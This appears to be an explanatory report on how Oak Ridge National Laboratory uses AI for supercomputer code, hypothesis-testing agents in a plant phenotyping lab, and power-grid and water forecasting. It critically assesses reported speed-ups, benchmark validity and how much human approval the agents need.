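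Copilot returned up to ten suggestions for each prompt, and the team scored them as a set. A set scored 0 if no suggestion was correct, 0.5 if one was correct and the others were wrong but used the right programming system, and 0.75 if all were correct. Copilot never scored 1, which required it to return a single, correct suggestion.

In C++, the simplest CUDA prompt scored 0.75 on AXPY and on two matrix-multiplication kernels. The same prompt for HIP, the system for Frontier's chips, scored 0.75 on AXPY but 0 on both matrix kernels. Godoy and colleagues thought the amount of public code for each system might explain the differences, since Codex learned from such code. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Adding "function" to the CUDA prompt cut the matrix-matrix multiplication score from 0.75 to 0, while adding "subroutine" to Fortran prompts turned many zeros into partial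 successes.

These scores are now of historical interest, but the team's method had a lasting weakness for supercomputing because it measured whether code was correct, not how fast it ran. The team's later studies also looked at speed. According to ORNL's *SC'25 Artifact Repository*, a comparison with Meta's Llama-2 found that Copilot's code was more reliable, while Llama-2's was better optimised when it worked. In 2024 the team used ChatGPT to write ChatBLAS, a library of basic vector operations that matched or beat the chipmakers' libraries in some tests.

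In a larger study in 2025, language models translated 11 parallel Fortran codes into C and C++. The team examined more than 1,650 translations and judged over 95% of them well ported. Some ran up to about ten times as fast as the Fortran on the same hardware, one 64-core processor and one NVIDIA GPU. The longest Fortran code, a stand-in for a full quantum physics application, was just over 200 lines. CReSS is more than a thousand times as long, and an agent working on a program that long also has to track how hundreds of files depend on one another.

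### ChatHPC

The team next gave a small model special training. ChatHPC is a set of tools for making assistants from Code Llama, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Each assistant is for a particular job in high-performance computing (HPC). A separate, similarly named ORNL project, *chatHPC*, is about language models for supercomputer users.

Valero-Lara describes a three-step method in *ChatHPC*. The team first trains the model on a few kilobytes of examples, then tests the assistant to find gaps in its knowledge. Experts then write more examples to fill those gaps. Training takes no more than 15 minutes on two NVIDIA GPUs because it leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra parameters. These parameters take up about 100 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for Code Llama.

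The table gives the percentage of test prompts that each assistant passed, with the result for OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

| Assistant's subject | First version | After expert examples | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkos (portable code) | 70.5 | 85.8 | 48.3 |
| ADIOS2 (reading and writing data) | 40.9 | 100 | 25.0 |
| MAGMA (linear algebra) | 44.3 | 94.9 | 0 |
| IRIS (sharing tasks among chips) | 87.3 | none needed | 35.0 |
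| ChatPORT (translating CUDA) | 36.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

ORNL summarises this as "trustworthiness" up to 90% higher than GPT-4o's. The assistants did best against GPT-4o on specialised software, where a few good examples can teach a model a lot. On CUDA translation, a more common task, ChatPORT only matched GPT-4o after the extra training.

The scores after refinement probably overstate how well the assistants perform. The test questions differed from the training examples, but the team used the test failures to decide what further examples to write, so the refined assistants were in effect trained for that test. A fresh set of questions would be a fairer measure. Valero-Lara's slides also list overfitting, in which a model does well on problems like its examples and poorly on others, as an open question.

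GPT-4o was also more than a year old when the team presented ChatHPC at the SC25 conference in November 2025. *ChatMPI* (Valero-Lara, 2026), a January 2026 presentation, added a comparison with the newer GPT-5. ChatMPI is an assistant for MPI, the standard way for parts of a program on different processors or nodes to exchange data. Both ChatMPI and GPT-5 wrote correct code for every test problem in four groups, although GPT-5 had no special training.

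ChatMPI's best code still ran faster than GPT-5's, by a factor of 4 on dense matrix and vector operations and by 1.9 to 2.8 in the other groups. The difference came largely from how the programs moved data. For one matrix multiplication, GPT-5's code gave every process a full copy of a matrix, while ChatMPI's code divided the data and the work equally among the processes.

The fourfold figure is a peak, and it compares ChatMPI's code with another AI model's code, not with code written by an MPI expert. The team measured it on a 32-core Intel processor, so it does not show how the code would perform across thousands of Frontier's nodes, where communication takes longer and dividing the work well matters more. For sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, the team had to train ChatMPI on every storage format in the test.

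It is unclear how long small specialised assistants will be worth making for ORNL. They are cheap, and the laboratory can run them on its own machines, which is useful for sensitive code. But GPT-5 closed the gap in correctness on these tests in one generation, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The examples that ORNL's experts wrote may stay useful longer than the assistants, because the laboratory could also use them to instruct or test newer models.

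### From kernels to whole applications

All the speed-ups in ORNL's code-writing studies were measured on kernels or on the 200-line stand-in. They are evidence that AI can write fast routines, but they don't establish how much faster a full application would run, because under Amdahl's law that also depends on how much of its run time those routines take.

*Toward Agentic HPC* (2026), presented at a conference in June, describes a test on the laboratory's supercomputers in which agents managed simulations for materials design and weather modelling. The agents reached solutions up to 1.7 times as fast as evolutionary algorithms, which try many settings, keep the best and vary them at random. The gain came from better searching, and the comparison does not show that the simulation code ran any faster or that an agent would beat an expert who already knew which settings to try.

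The best evidence that AI can speed up whole applications comes from outside ORNL. The agent that worked on CReSS made the full typhoon simulation run 5.1 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, it must have sped up code that took at least about four-fifths of the original run time. Other teams used AI in 2026 to move the ocean model FESOM2 out of Fortran, and *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes the same kind of work on the atmospheric model NICAM.

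The speedup also depends on how good the old code was. The photon function was 13.8 times as fast as Geant4's original for ordinary processors, but only 3% faster than the experts' GPU version. The other Geant4 function, for which Jha and colleagues knew of no existing GPU version, became 23.5 times as fast. They left measuring the effect of both on a complete Geant4 simulation to future work. An agent will therefore tend to produce its largest speedups on old code that nobody has moved to GPUs. Applications that already run well on Frontier have less to gain, although even a 10% saving on a program that uses millions of node-hours would free a lot of machine time.

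### The Rescale project

The DOE has made code modernisation part of the Genesis Mission. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory list translating old Fortran and C++ simulation codes among 21 topics in the programme's call for proposals. But none of the nine projects that Oak Ridge National Laboratory leads is mainly about tuning code, and other DOE research programmes funded ChatHPC.

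ORNL is a partner in a related project, the Agentic HPC Pipeline Initiative, which aims to make the laboratories' simulation codes easier for manufacturers to use. In June 2026, Rescale, a San Francisco company that sells a platform for engineering simulations, announced the proposal with ORNL, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Rescale, 2026). The DOE chose it for funding in July. Peter Nugent of Berkeley leads the project, and Ramanan Sankaran leads ORNL's part.

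It will start with three codes: WarpX from Berkeley, LiDO from Livermore and Adamantine from ORNL. Companies often need help from laboratory scientists to use them. An engineer has to divide the object into a mesh of small cells, choose suitable hardware, adjust the program that solves the equations and decide how often to save the simulation's state in case the machine fails. Rescale's agents are meant to handle these steps, then monitor the simulation and help analyse the results. Sankaran said in June that the company's agents were already running some of ORNL's manufacturing codes.

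Rescale says the project aims to cut the expertise and time needed to run the simulations by more than fivefold. The company did not say how long the work takes now or how it would measure expertise, and it has a commercial interest in the project's success. Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects* still describes the partnership agreements as pending.

The agents would mostly save the engineer's time, since the simulation itself may take as long as before. If an engineer spends ten days setting up a simulation that runs for two, cutting the set-up time fivefold would reduce the total from twelve days to four. The partners could test this by giving the same design problem to engineers with and without the agents, and having laboratory scientists check both sets of results. The check matters because an engineer who could not have set up the simulation may also be unable to tell when an agent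 has set it up wrongly.

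## AI agents that propose and test hypotheses at Oak Ridge, 2025 to 2026

Rescale's agents would run simulations for engineers who already know what they want to find out. ORNL is also building agents for an earlier stage of research, when scientists are still working out what might explain a result and which experiment to do next. The best documented of these systems examines images of plants in an ORNL greenhouse and suggests reasons for changes in their growth.

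### The hypothesis cycle

Suppose that one variety of plant grows well in soil with enough nickel to stunt the others. An AI system for finding out why would go through roughly these steps:

1. Search published papers and the laboratory's own data for what scientists already know about the variety and about nickel.
2. Propose explanations. The roots might keep the nickel out, or the plant might absorb it and store it where it does no harm.
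3. Rank the explanations by how plausible they are and how much it would cost to test them.
4. Run the most useful test, which may be a simulation, a new analysis of old data or an experiment.
5. Raise or lower the probability of each explanation to fit the result. Then return to step 3, or to step 2 if none of the explanations fits.

A language model can do much of the first three steps. The fourth needs a simulation program or an instrument, and the fifth is a calculation. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation *h* after a result *y* is

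P(*h* | *y*) = P(*y* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*y*).

A result supports an explanation if it was more likely under that explanation than under the others. Many systems automate only some of the steps in proposing and testing explanations, so "AI-driven discovery" can describe a program that generated an explanation or one that only fitted a curve to the data.

### Choosing the next experiment

One standard way to choose a test is to estimate how much it would reduce the uncertainty about which explanation is right. Statisticians measure that uncertainty as entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the explanations. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, and the entropy falls to 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment *e* is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

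EIG(*e*) = *H*(now) − Σ P(*y* | *e*) × *H*(after *y*),

where the sum runs over the possible results *y*.

In the nickel example, a chemical test of the leaves might have a 90% chance of finding a lot of nickel if the plant stores it and a 10% chance if the roots keep it out. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a high reading would raise the probability of storage from 50% to 90%, and a low one would cut it to 10%. Either result would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the test would provide 0.53 bits of information. A photograph of the roots would provide only 0.03 bits if it had a 60% chance of showing a thick mat under one explanation and a 40% chance under the other.

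The ranking of the chemical test and the photograph can change depending on how long each takes. If the test takes 10 hours of work and the photograph takes one, the test still gives more information per hour (0.053 bits against 0.029). If the test takes 24 hours, the photograph gives more per hour. But a second photograph of the same roots would show much the same thing, so even dozens of them would not give certainty.

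The formula can only compare explanations that are on the list. If the plant did well because its pot got more water, both tests might still favour one of the two wrong answers.

### The Genesis models team's framework

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet, describes a multi-agent framework built on the best reasoning models from US companies. The agents are meant to manage production as well as work on hypotheses, simulations and experiments. The team is also adapting specialised foundation models and surrogates for fields such as materials, chemistry and biology. These models' predictions guide the experiments. In the nickel example, a reasoning model might generate the hypothesis that the plant stores the metal, and a biology model might estimate how much nickel its leaves should then contain.

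The team plans to keep the models and agents in a searchable repository, with a card describing each one, and to publish tests of their scientific validity and safety. The fact sheet includes no results from such tests.

*Agents and the Genesis Mission*, a set of draft slides, distinguishes agent workflows from agent networks. Agents in a workflow follow a fixed sequence of steps and choose only details such as which tool to use. Agents in a network can also choose which other agents to consult or give work to. A network adapts better to surprises, but a workflow is easier to reproduce and audit.

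The slides recommend three software packages for different jobs. LangGraph suits structured reasoning that someone may need to audit, and Microsoft's Agent Framework suits groups of agents that debate or criticise a plan. Academy, from the University of Chicago, is for agents that must run for long periods across supercomputers and laboratory instruments. ORNL's plant system uses Academy.

### The plant laboratory

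The Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory (APPL) measures plants' observable traits, or phenotypes, such as height and leaf area. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a conveyor that carries up to 520 trays along a 700-foot track, day and night. At five stations, cameras and other sensors image the plants in ordinary colour and at other wavelengths, and measure their temperature, three-dimensional shape and chlorophyll fluorescence, a faint glow that varies with photosynthesis. The laboratory can image up to 10,400 plants in a trial lasting several weeks.

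ORNL has since added root imaging. ORNL's *First-of-its-kind automated root imaging platform speeds plant discoveries* describes growing plants in flat, clear boxes of soil with a sliding cover that keeps out the light. A robot removes the cover, and two cameras photograph the roots through a 30 by 40 cm window. One takes colour pictures of the root structure, and the other uses near-infrared light to show water. Scientists used to dig up roots to study them, so they could measure each plant only once.

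Oak Ridge is a member of the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), one of the first Genesis projects. Its other members are Argonne, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest (PNNL). The project's two Genesis challenges are to improve the production of biological materials and to use microbes to extract critical minerals (PNNL, 2026). Berkeley Lab expects OPAL's foundation models to eventually control agents that manage investigations on their own.

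ORNL's part of the minerals work is based on the idea that plants could collect useful metals from soils too poor to mine. ORNL's *Welcome to the Advanced Plant Phenotyping Laboratory* describes a plan to study how poplars capture rare earth elements, which high-tech industries need. Scientists there also want to know when a plant grows its roots more than its shoots, how drought changes this, and which roots attract helpful microbes. People chose these questions before the agents started work.

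### The models on Frontier and their accuracy

The main AI model that the plant system runs on Frontier marks the parts of an image that belong to the plant, a task called segmentation. Ordinary code then uses the marked image, called a mask, to calculate traits such as leaf area. Every hour, the system prepares the newest images and sends them to Frontier, which analyses about 2,000 a day.

Two agents handle requests from scientists. The Co-Scientist agent runs in the American Science Cloud and uses a language model to interpret questions, write analysis code and explain the results. A compute agent on Frontier finds the images it needs and runs the segmentation model on any that do not have masks yet.

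ORNL has also trained a foundation model for plant images, described in *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (Guo, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut more than 160,000 unlabelled images into over 10 million tiles, hid half of each tile, and trained the network to fill in the hidden half. They then added a small segmentation network and trained and tested it on 55 hand-labelled images of poplars.

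The masks scored 0.87 for overlap with the hand-drawn ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar network trained on everyday photographs scored 0.80. The difference was larger with only a tenth of the labels, at 0.75 against 0.60. Accuracy with few labels matters because outlining every leaf takes a long time.

The leaf areas calculated from the masks differed from manual measurements by 14.2% on average. Guo and colleagues had few manual measurements for comparison and call the evidence preliminary. An error of that size may be tolerable for spotting a plant that has suddenly wilted, especially if the error is the same in every picture of it, but it is too large for ranking plants whose leaf areas differ by a few per cent.

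### What the agents did in the nickel trial

In spring 2026, scientists used the system in a 40-day trial of 360 plants of pennycress, an oilseed crop, to test how different varieties respond to nickel. Rosendo and colleagues present a session between a biologist and the Co-Scientist agent. They call it representative of real sessions, but it is not a transcript.

The biologist told the agent to find larger plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30% between two images taken on 3 May. The agent found five. It suggested that a temporary watering failure was the most likely cause and advised the scientists to check the watering system. Technicians watered the plants, and by 11:15 the next morning four of the five had recovered.

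In this small but complete hypothesis cycle, the biologist chose what to look for, the agent proposed an explanation and a check, people watered the plants, and the agent analysed the result. The explanation kept the scientists from mistaking a lack of water for nickel poisoning. An experienced grower who saw the wilted plants would probably have thought of it too, so the agent's main contribution was to find those plants quickly among hundreds.

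The agent then overstated the evidence by writing that the recovery confirmed the watering failure. Plants that wilt at midday can recover overnight without help. Checking a record from the watering system, or leaving a few affected plants unwatered a little longer, would have been a better test.

The agent made a more serious mistake when the biologist asked for the five plants with the largest leaf area. The top plant had 110 mm² of leaf and grew in soil with 200 mg of nickel per kilogram. The agent said its leaf area was well above that of plants grown without nickel and recommended the variety as a candidate for breeding. But two plants on the same list had grown without nickel, and their leaf areas were only 2 to 3% smaller. The comparison also used one plant for each combination of variety and nickel level. If the measurement error was close to the 14% that Guo and colleagues found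 for poplars using a different model, the order of the list means very little.

Leaf area also measures how well a plant tolerates nickel, not how much it absorbs. A plant whose roots keep nickel out may look as healthy as one that stores it, but only the second would be useful for collecting metal. To tell them apart, scientists need to measure the nickel in the plant.

### From 168 hours to under a minute

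ORNL's *Transforming biodesign for the nation's energy and security* reports that AI cut the time to analyse the laboratory's images from 168 hours to less than a minute, but does not explain how ORNL measured either number. According to Rosendo and colleagues, a scientist spent only about 12 hours on the analysis before the new system, at two hours a day for six days. They estimate that analysis is now about 600 times as fast, while a fall from 168 hours to less than a minute would make it more than 10,000 times as fast.

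The two starting figures, 168 hours and 12 hours, probably measure different things. A week has 168 hours, and ORNL described the same work in May as replacing "week-long detection cycles". That would make 168 hours the time scientists waited for an answer and 12 hours the time they spent working on it.

An answer takes less than a minute when Frontier has already made the masks. If the system has to make them for eight plants, the answer takes about five minutes, but it can take between 30 minutes and two hours if other users' jobs are ahead in Frontier's queue. Because the system processes pictures every hour, most masks are ready before anyone asks, but a scientist may have to wait for the newest pictures.

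Faster analysis shortens the whole study much less than it shortens the analysis itself. If the plants take four weeks (672 hours) to grow and the analysis then takes 168 hours, the study takes 840 hours. Cutting the analysis to a minute reduces the total to about 672 hours, making the study 1.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law implies that even instant analysis could not improve on that unless the plants grew faster. If the true saving is 12 hours, the study gets less than 2% shorter.

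At an event in February 2026, Darío Gil predicted that AI could make research a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Plant trials would be hard to speed up that much. To get close, scientists would have to replace most of the trials with reliable simulations, or learn enough from seedlings to stop early.

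More importantly, scientists now get answers while the plants are still growing. If a watering fault ruined a trial and nobody noticed until the final analysis, the team would need a second trial, and the two would take 1,680 hours under the old system. If an agent found the fault in time to save the plants, the team would finish in 672 hours, 2.5 times as fast. The fault in the nickel trial was much smaller, but it shows how early analysis could save a study.

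The system also measures about 100 times as many traits per trial. Scientists used to pick a few traits by hand, but the new system calculates the full set for every plant each time the plant passes the cameras. The biologists who took part expect to become at least twice as productive in trials where analysis is the bottleneck, though this would depend on whether they could use the time saved to run more trials.

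### Neutrons, magnets and microscopes

*Observation geometry for uncertainty-aware Hamiltonian inference and experimental design in quantum magnets* (Liu, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) shows a more formal way for AI to choose measurements. The team, which included scientists from ORNL and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the magnet nickel phosphorus trisulfide (NiPS₃) to learn how strongly the nickel atoms' spins, which behave like tiny magnets, affect one another.

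Physicists study these forces by firing neutrons at a sample and recording how the neutrons' direction and energy change. They then look for interaction strengths that would produce the same pattern. The equation for NiPS₃ has nine unknown numbers. Trying ten values of each in every combination would take a billion simulations, so the team trained a surrogate model to predict the neutron pattern for any set of nine values.

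Liu and colleagues used the surrogate with Bayes' rule to find the whole range of values that fit the data. This is more informative than a single best fit because quite different values can produce nearly the same pattern. For example, near the values from an earlier study, changing the two numbers that describe the spins' preferred directions had little effect on the pattern from a crystal, so a good match would be weak evidence that those two numbers were right.

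The method also helps decide what to measure next by favouring measurements with a higher expected information gain. A powder is easier to prepare than a large crystal, but its grains point in all directions, which blurs the pattern. A crystal keeps the directional detail, though each angle shows only part of it. The team used powder results to narrow the range of values before choosing crystal measurements, which changed the measurements the method selected. The final range of values closely reproduced both the powder and the crystal data.

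In this case AI analysed the data and helped choose the experiment, but physicists supplied the hypothesis. They wrote the equation and chose to let some interaction strengths differ, though the earlier study had assumed they were equal. If the equation leaves out a force that exists in the real magnet, the method may adjust the nine numbers in a way that hides the omission.

Some of ORNL's agents only do analysis. *SasAgent* (Ding and Do, 2025) describes a system for small-angle scattering, a technique for studying structures much larger than single atoms by measuring how a sample scatters neutrons or X-rays. The scientist chooses the sample and the question, and a coordinating agent passes each request to an agent that calculates a material's scattering properties, one that generates synthetic data or one that fits a model to measurements.

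LOOP, an ORNL system for printing metal parts, is at the other extreme. It monitors each part as it forms and adjusts the printer without waiting for a person, but its purpose is to make a good part, which doesn't require a new hypothesis about how metals behave.

In automated microscopy, AI comes closer to proposing the explanation. In *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026), a program searches for formulas that fit the microscope's measurements, and a language model evaluates which make physical sense. Earlier systems of this kind chose from hypotheses that people had written in advance. The researchers tested the method on ferroelectrics, materials whose electric polarisation flips when a voltage is applied. A formula that fits the data and that the language model rates as plausible is still only a candidate until it predicts a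 measurement that the program did not use to find it.

### Who runs the science

Rafael Ferreira da Silva, who works on the plant system at ORNL, expects agents to take over much of the work of running experiments. At an AI exhibition in Washington in May 2026, he said the field was moving beyond AI as a research assistant to agents that "actively run the science", according to ORNL. Scientists would be "on the loop where it matters most". A person *on* the loop watches the system and steps in when necessary, rather than approving each important step beforehand as a person *in* the loop does.

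Gil described AI more modestly during a February visit to Brookhaven National Laboratory, calling it a tool that should help scientists "ask even better questions", as Zhang reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). He also said that some problems lack suitable data or need AI methods that do not exist yet. On this view, scientists first have to decide whether AI suits the problem. They would then approve the hypothesis and the experiment, and judge what the result means.

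The two men are closer than these remarks suggest, since the programme Gil directs also aims to build agents that test hypotheses. In practice, they differ on when a person has to give approval. If scientists must approve every step, an agent that finishes an analysis at midnight may have to wait until morning. If they only supervise, they need to set limits in advance, such as how far an agent may change the watering or how many node-hours it may use. They also need alarms, a way to stop the system, and someone with enough time to watch it.

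ORNL's plant system still works mostly as Gil describes. The Co-Scientist agent can write and run code on existing data without approval, in a restricted environment, and it gives the scientist the code along with the answer. For a larger analysis, it must agree on a plan with the scientist and get confirmation before the compute agent starts work on Frontier. The September paper on the system, which Ferreira da Silva co-wrote, describes this step as keeping a human in the loop.

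The system also records each agent's decisions, the code it ran and the data and model it used, which adds less than 1% to the running time. A scientist can ask the agent to check a report against this record, but Rosendo and colleagues warn that a language model may miss its own mistakes. In their example session, the agent made a mistake that a person could easily catch. When the biologist asked for the phenotypes of the best plants, it answered "BESC-856", which appears to be the code for a plant variety.

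A record of this kind can show which images and code produced the ranking of nickel-tolerant plants, but someone who understands the experiment still has to read the conclusion to recognize that a 2% difference in leaf area is too small to matter.

ORNL plans to give the agents more control in its work on poplars and rare earths by letting them adjust growing conditions automatically. How much approval an agent needs will probably depend on the action. An agent could reasonably take an extra photograph without asking, because this uses few resources and doesn't harm the plant. Changing the watering, however, affects every later measurement of that plant, and cutting the plant up to test for metals removes it from the trial.

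## Grid and water forecasts for energy planning, 2026

A wrong decision about the power grid can leave a city without power. The AI tools that ORNL and its partners are building for energy planners leave the decisions to people and speed up the calculations behind them, some about electricity and others about the water that power stations need.

### What grid planners calculate

Planners need to know whether power stations can meet demand without overloading any line, and whether they still could if a line or a station failed. They also need to know how a new power station or data centre would change the answers. This requires solving the power-flow problem, which is to calculate how much power each line carries, given how much enters and leaves the grid at each junction.

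Electricity spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths that impede it least. In the simplest version of the problem, the power supplied at junction *i* minus the power used there is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) / *x*ᵢⱼ.

Each term in the sum is the flow from *i* to a neighbouring junction *j*. The phase angle *θ* is the timing of a junction's alternating voltage compared with the rest of the grid, and the reactance *x* measures how strongly a line impedes alternating current. A computer solves for all the angles together, then calculates the flows and compares each with its line's limit.

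Suppose a power station at A sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a town at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two others connect A to B and B to C. The three lines are identical and can carry 80 MW each. The route through B impedes the current twice as much, so it carries 30 MW while the direct line carries 60 MW. If the direct line fails, all 90 MW goes through B and overloads both remaining lines. To prevent this, the operator has to limit the supply from A to 80 MW even when all three lines are working.

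Now suppose a company wants to put a 30 MW data centre at B, and the station raises its output to 120 MW to supply it. With all the lines working, they carry 70, 50 and 20 MW, which looks fine, but if either line from A fails, the other has to carry the full 120 MW. The planner might ask for a new line or a data centre that can cut its demand quickly.

The full version of the problem also includes the voltage at each junction and the power lost as heat. Its equations are nonlinear, so the program starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The full version still describes a grid that has settled after a change. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* lists a separate project, led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), on the brief electrical surges that occur before the grid settles.

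### Why the cases multiply

A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 possible pairs of failures, and about 166 million sets of three. The US grid is much larger, with more than 600,000 miles of transmission lines, according to the Exascale Computing Project. Planners also have to test each failure at different levels of demand, because a line running at half its capacity at night may reach its limit on a hot afternoon.

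Darío Gil of the Department of Energy gave an example from Texas in an interview with *POWER* magazine. Planners there might consider 4,000 failures, more than 1,000 places to connect something new, and ten different days of demand, each divided into 288 five-minute steps. These combine to make about 11.5 billion cases, which Gil rounded to 10 billion. He said the work would take 20 years by conventional methods, which works out to about 16 cases a second.

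A large enough computer can do a lot of this without AI. In a project called ExaSGD, scientists ran a detailed model of a grid with 10,000 junctions on Frontier, aiming to beat the industry's 30-minute standard for short-term response (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2024). They looked for the best way to run the grid under each failure, which is harder than calculating the power flows. ExecutiveGov reported that the software processed 100,000 combinations of failures and weather in 20 minutes on 9,000 nodes. That is 3,000 node-hours, far more than a utility could devote to the task every half hour, although the same software can handle smaller problems on ordinary GPUs.

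### Screening with a surrogate model

A surrogate model can reduce the number of full simulations. Engineers first simulate several thousand cases, varying the demand, the output of each station and which components are out of service. They then train a neural network to predict line flows and voltages from these inputs. The network estimates the flows and voltages for the remaining cases and flags those that would bring part of the grid close to a limit.

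Researchers trained a network of this type on simulations of thousands of operating conditions (Georgia Tech, 2026). It estimates the security of a large grid orders of magnitude faster than operators' current methods. Georgia Tech professor Santiago Grijalva said operators currently have to wait for lengthy calculations.

The full simulation still has to check the cases that the network flags, because some will be false alarms. An operator who acted on one might needlessly cut the output of a cheap power station. Engineers also need to check a sample of the cases that the network passes. A missed overload is much worse than a false alarm, which takes only some computing time if the simulation catches it. Engineers might therefore have the network flag any line above 90% of its limit.

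Suppose the network flags 9,500 of the 499,500 pairs of failures and passes the other 490,000. Engineers simulate all the flagged pairs and a random 3,000 of the others, or 12,500 pairs in total. That is a fortieth of all the pairs, so screening can be at most 40 times as fast as simulating every pair, even if the network takes no time.

If none of the 3,000 sampled pairs turns out to be dangerous, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the passed pairs is, which could still mean as many as about 490 dangerous pairs. A random sample can show that a network is often wrong, but it is unlikely to catch a few serious misses. Engineers can improve their chances of finding those by also checking cases near the limits and cases unlike any in the training set.

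They can already screen failures quickly by solving the simple equation above instead of the full problem. A surrogate is therefore most useful if it also catches problems that the simple equation leaves out, such as low voltage.

### The laboratories' grid model

ORNL and eight other laboratories are developing a grid model. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, leads the work, with ORNL and Argonne as co-leads. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science* (2026), the training data will include grid control data, records of adverse events and stress test results.

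Some of the data belongs to companies that may not want to share it. The National Laboratory of the Rockies describes work on federated learning, in which each utility can train a copy of the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the parameters.

The model is intended for grid operators. Marcelo Elizondo of PNNL said they can have as little as three hours to make important decisions when reviewing electricity market data. Operators are to test whether the model helps with planning, forecasting and these decisions. The team also wants to analyse large storms, which can knock out several components at once (Medeiros Coad, 2026, *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*). Argonne has developed a related set of agents called GridMind, which Pieper says gives operators recommendations without replacing them.

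The joint model's future in its present form is uncertain. *ModCon* (2026), a Department of Energy slide deck from May, lists the team, GridAI, among 16 "early seedling" groups that helped set the requirements for the Genesis platform. By July, NLR was writing about its part in these groups in the past tense.

Later in 2026 the DOE chose Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to lead a three-year, $14.2 million project on another grid model, GridFM. The lab's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* lists NLR among the many partners but not ORNL.

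Gil said that GridFM can speed up power-flow calculations by a factor of 100, which would cut the Texas study from 20 years to about two months. Brookhaven aims to simulate a billion cases in 24 hours, which would finish the Texas study in ten days. That is about 700 times as fast as Gil's figure for conventional methods, though some of the gain could come from using more computers.

The Department of Energy's broader targets for the grid, set out in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, are to make decisions 20 to 100 times as fast and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. Faster calculation alone would not achieve the second target, because fuel prices and the condition of power lines also affect costs and outages.

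The measured gains come from narrower tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2020) used a neural network to reduce the number of steps a power-flow program needs. Argonne National Laboratory trained an AI on past daily schedules of which power stations should run, then used it to give hints to the usual scheduling program. The grid operator for much of the central United States successfully tested an early version. ORNL contributed a neural network that imitates grid equipment whose inner workings the manufacturer may not disclose, according to FORNL, a group of the laboratory's friends and former staff.

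| Tool or programme | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model led by NLR | Faster, with no figure | Projected |
| DOE grid challenge | 20 to 100 times, for decisions | Target |
| Brookhaven's GridFM | 100 times, for power flow | Gil's statement; the Texas result is projected |
| PNNL's power-flow program | Nearly 3 times | Measured |
| Argonne's scheduling method | 12 times on average | Measured |
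| ORNL's equipment model | 10 to 20 times | Measured |

Argonne's method may be slower than a network that answers by itself, but the usual program still works out the final schedule, so a bad hint would mostly waste time. With a surrogate, a bad estimate can become a wrong answer unless someone checks it.

Some of the delay in connecting new power stations comes from faulty applications rather than slow computing. According to Gil, grid operators say that 80 to 90% of applications have faults. The DOE is developing agents to help applicants correct these before they apply, which he said could let the technical studies begin up to a year sooner. ORNL has also set up an institute to study how AI data centres can connect to the grid without making it less reliable.

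### Failures that rarely happen

The worst blackouts are rare, so a neural network trained on grid records will have very few examples to learn from. It may perform well on ordinary days but fail in a severe storm, when operators need it most.

The developers' main solution is to add simulated failures to the training data. Engineers know the equations for a grid whether or not a line is missing, so they can generate as many examples as their computing resources allow. Climate modellers face a harder problem because they have to train on cloud simulations that they do not fully trust.

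Simulations cannot cover every combination, though. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is developing surrogates for regional grids with thousands of components, and the challenge is making them work at that size without an enormous training set. Its team has used wildfire simulations and plans to add data from real emergencies to the training.

Engineers also have to decide which failures to simulate, and the historical record matters more for that decision. If each of two lines is out of service for one hour in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will be out in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. But if both lines cross the same forest, one fire could disable both. A surrogate may correctly calculate the effects of a double failure and still be of little help if nobody thought the combination worth testing.

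ORNL's researchers tested their equipment model on sudden changes in voltage and power flow, then repeated the process with data from a second manufacturer. The average error was below 5%. This is good evidence that the method can handle disturbances in a single type of equipment, but the tests so far are limited. The worst-case error could still be large, and a blackout involves many pieces of equipment at once.

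The laboratories have not reported a comparable test of the joint grid model. They could leave all failures of four or more components out of its training data, then compare its predictions for those cases with full simulations. They could also give it the state of a real grid just before a past storm and check whether it flags the lines that later overloaded.

### The nine projects ORNL leads

The nine Genesis projects that the DOE chose ORNL to lead in July 2026 do not include a grid model. They are:

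- designing fusion power plants with AI and robotics, under Katarzyna Borowiec;
- analysing scientific data on neuromorphic computers, which imitate features of the brain to save energy, under Prasanna Date;
- building custom foundation models for materials and manufacturing, under Stephen DeWitt;
- finding deposits of rare earth elements, under Xin Gu;
- managing network traffic between agents and experiments at different institutions, under Mariam Kiran;
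- forecasting surface water and groundwater, under Dan Lu;
- modelling soil processes, under Benjamin Sulman;
- forecasting water supply, streamflow and river temperature in the Tennessee Valley, under Dali Wang;
- developing alloys for fusion power plants, under Ying Yang.

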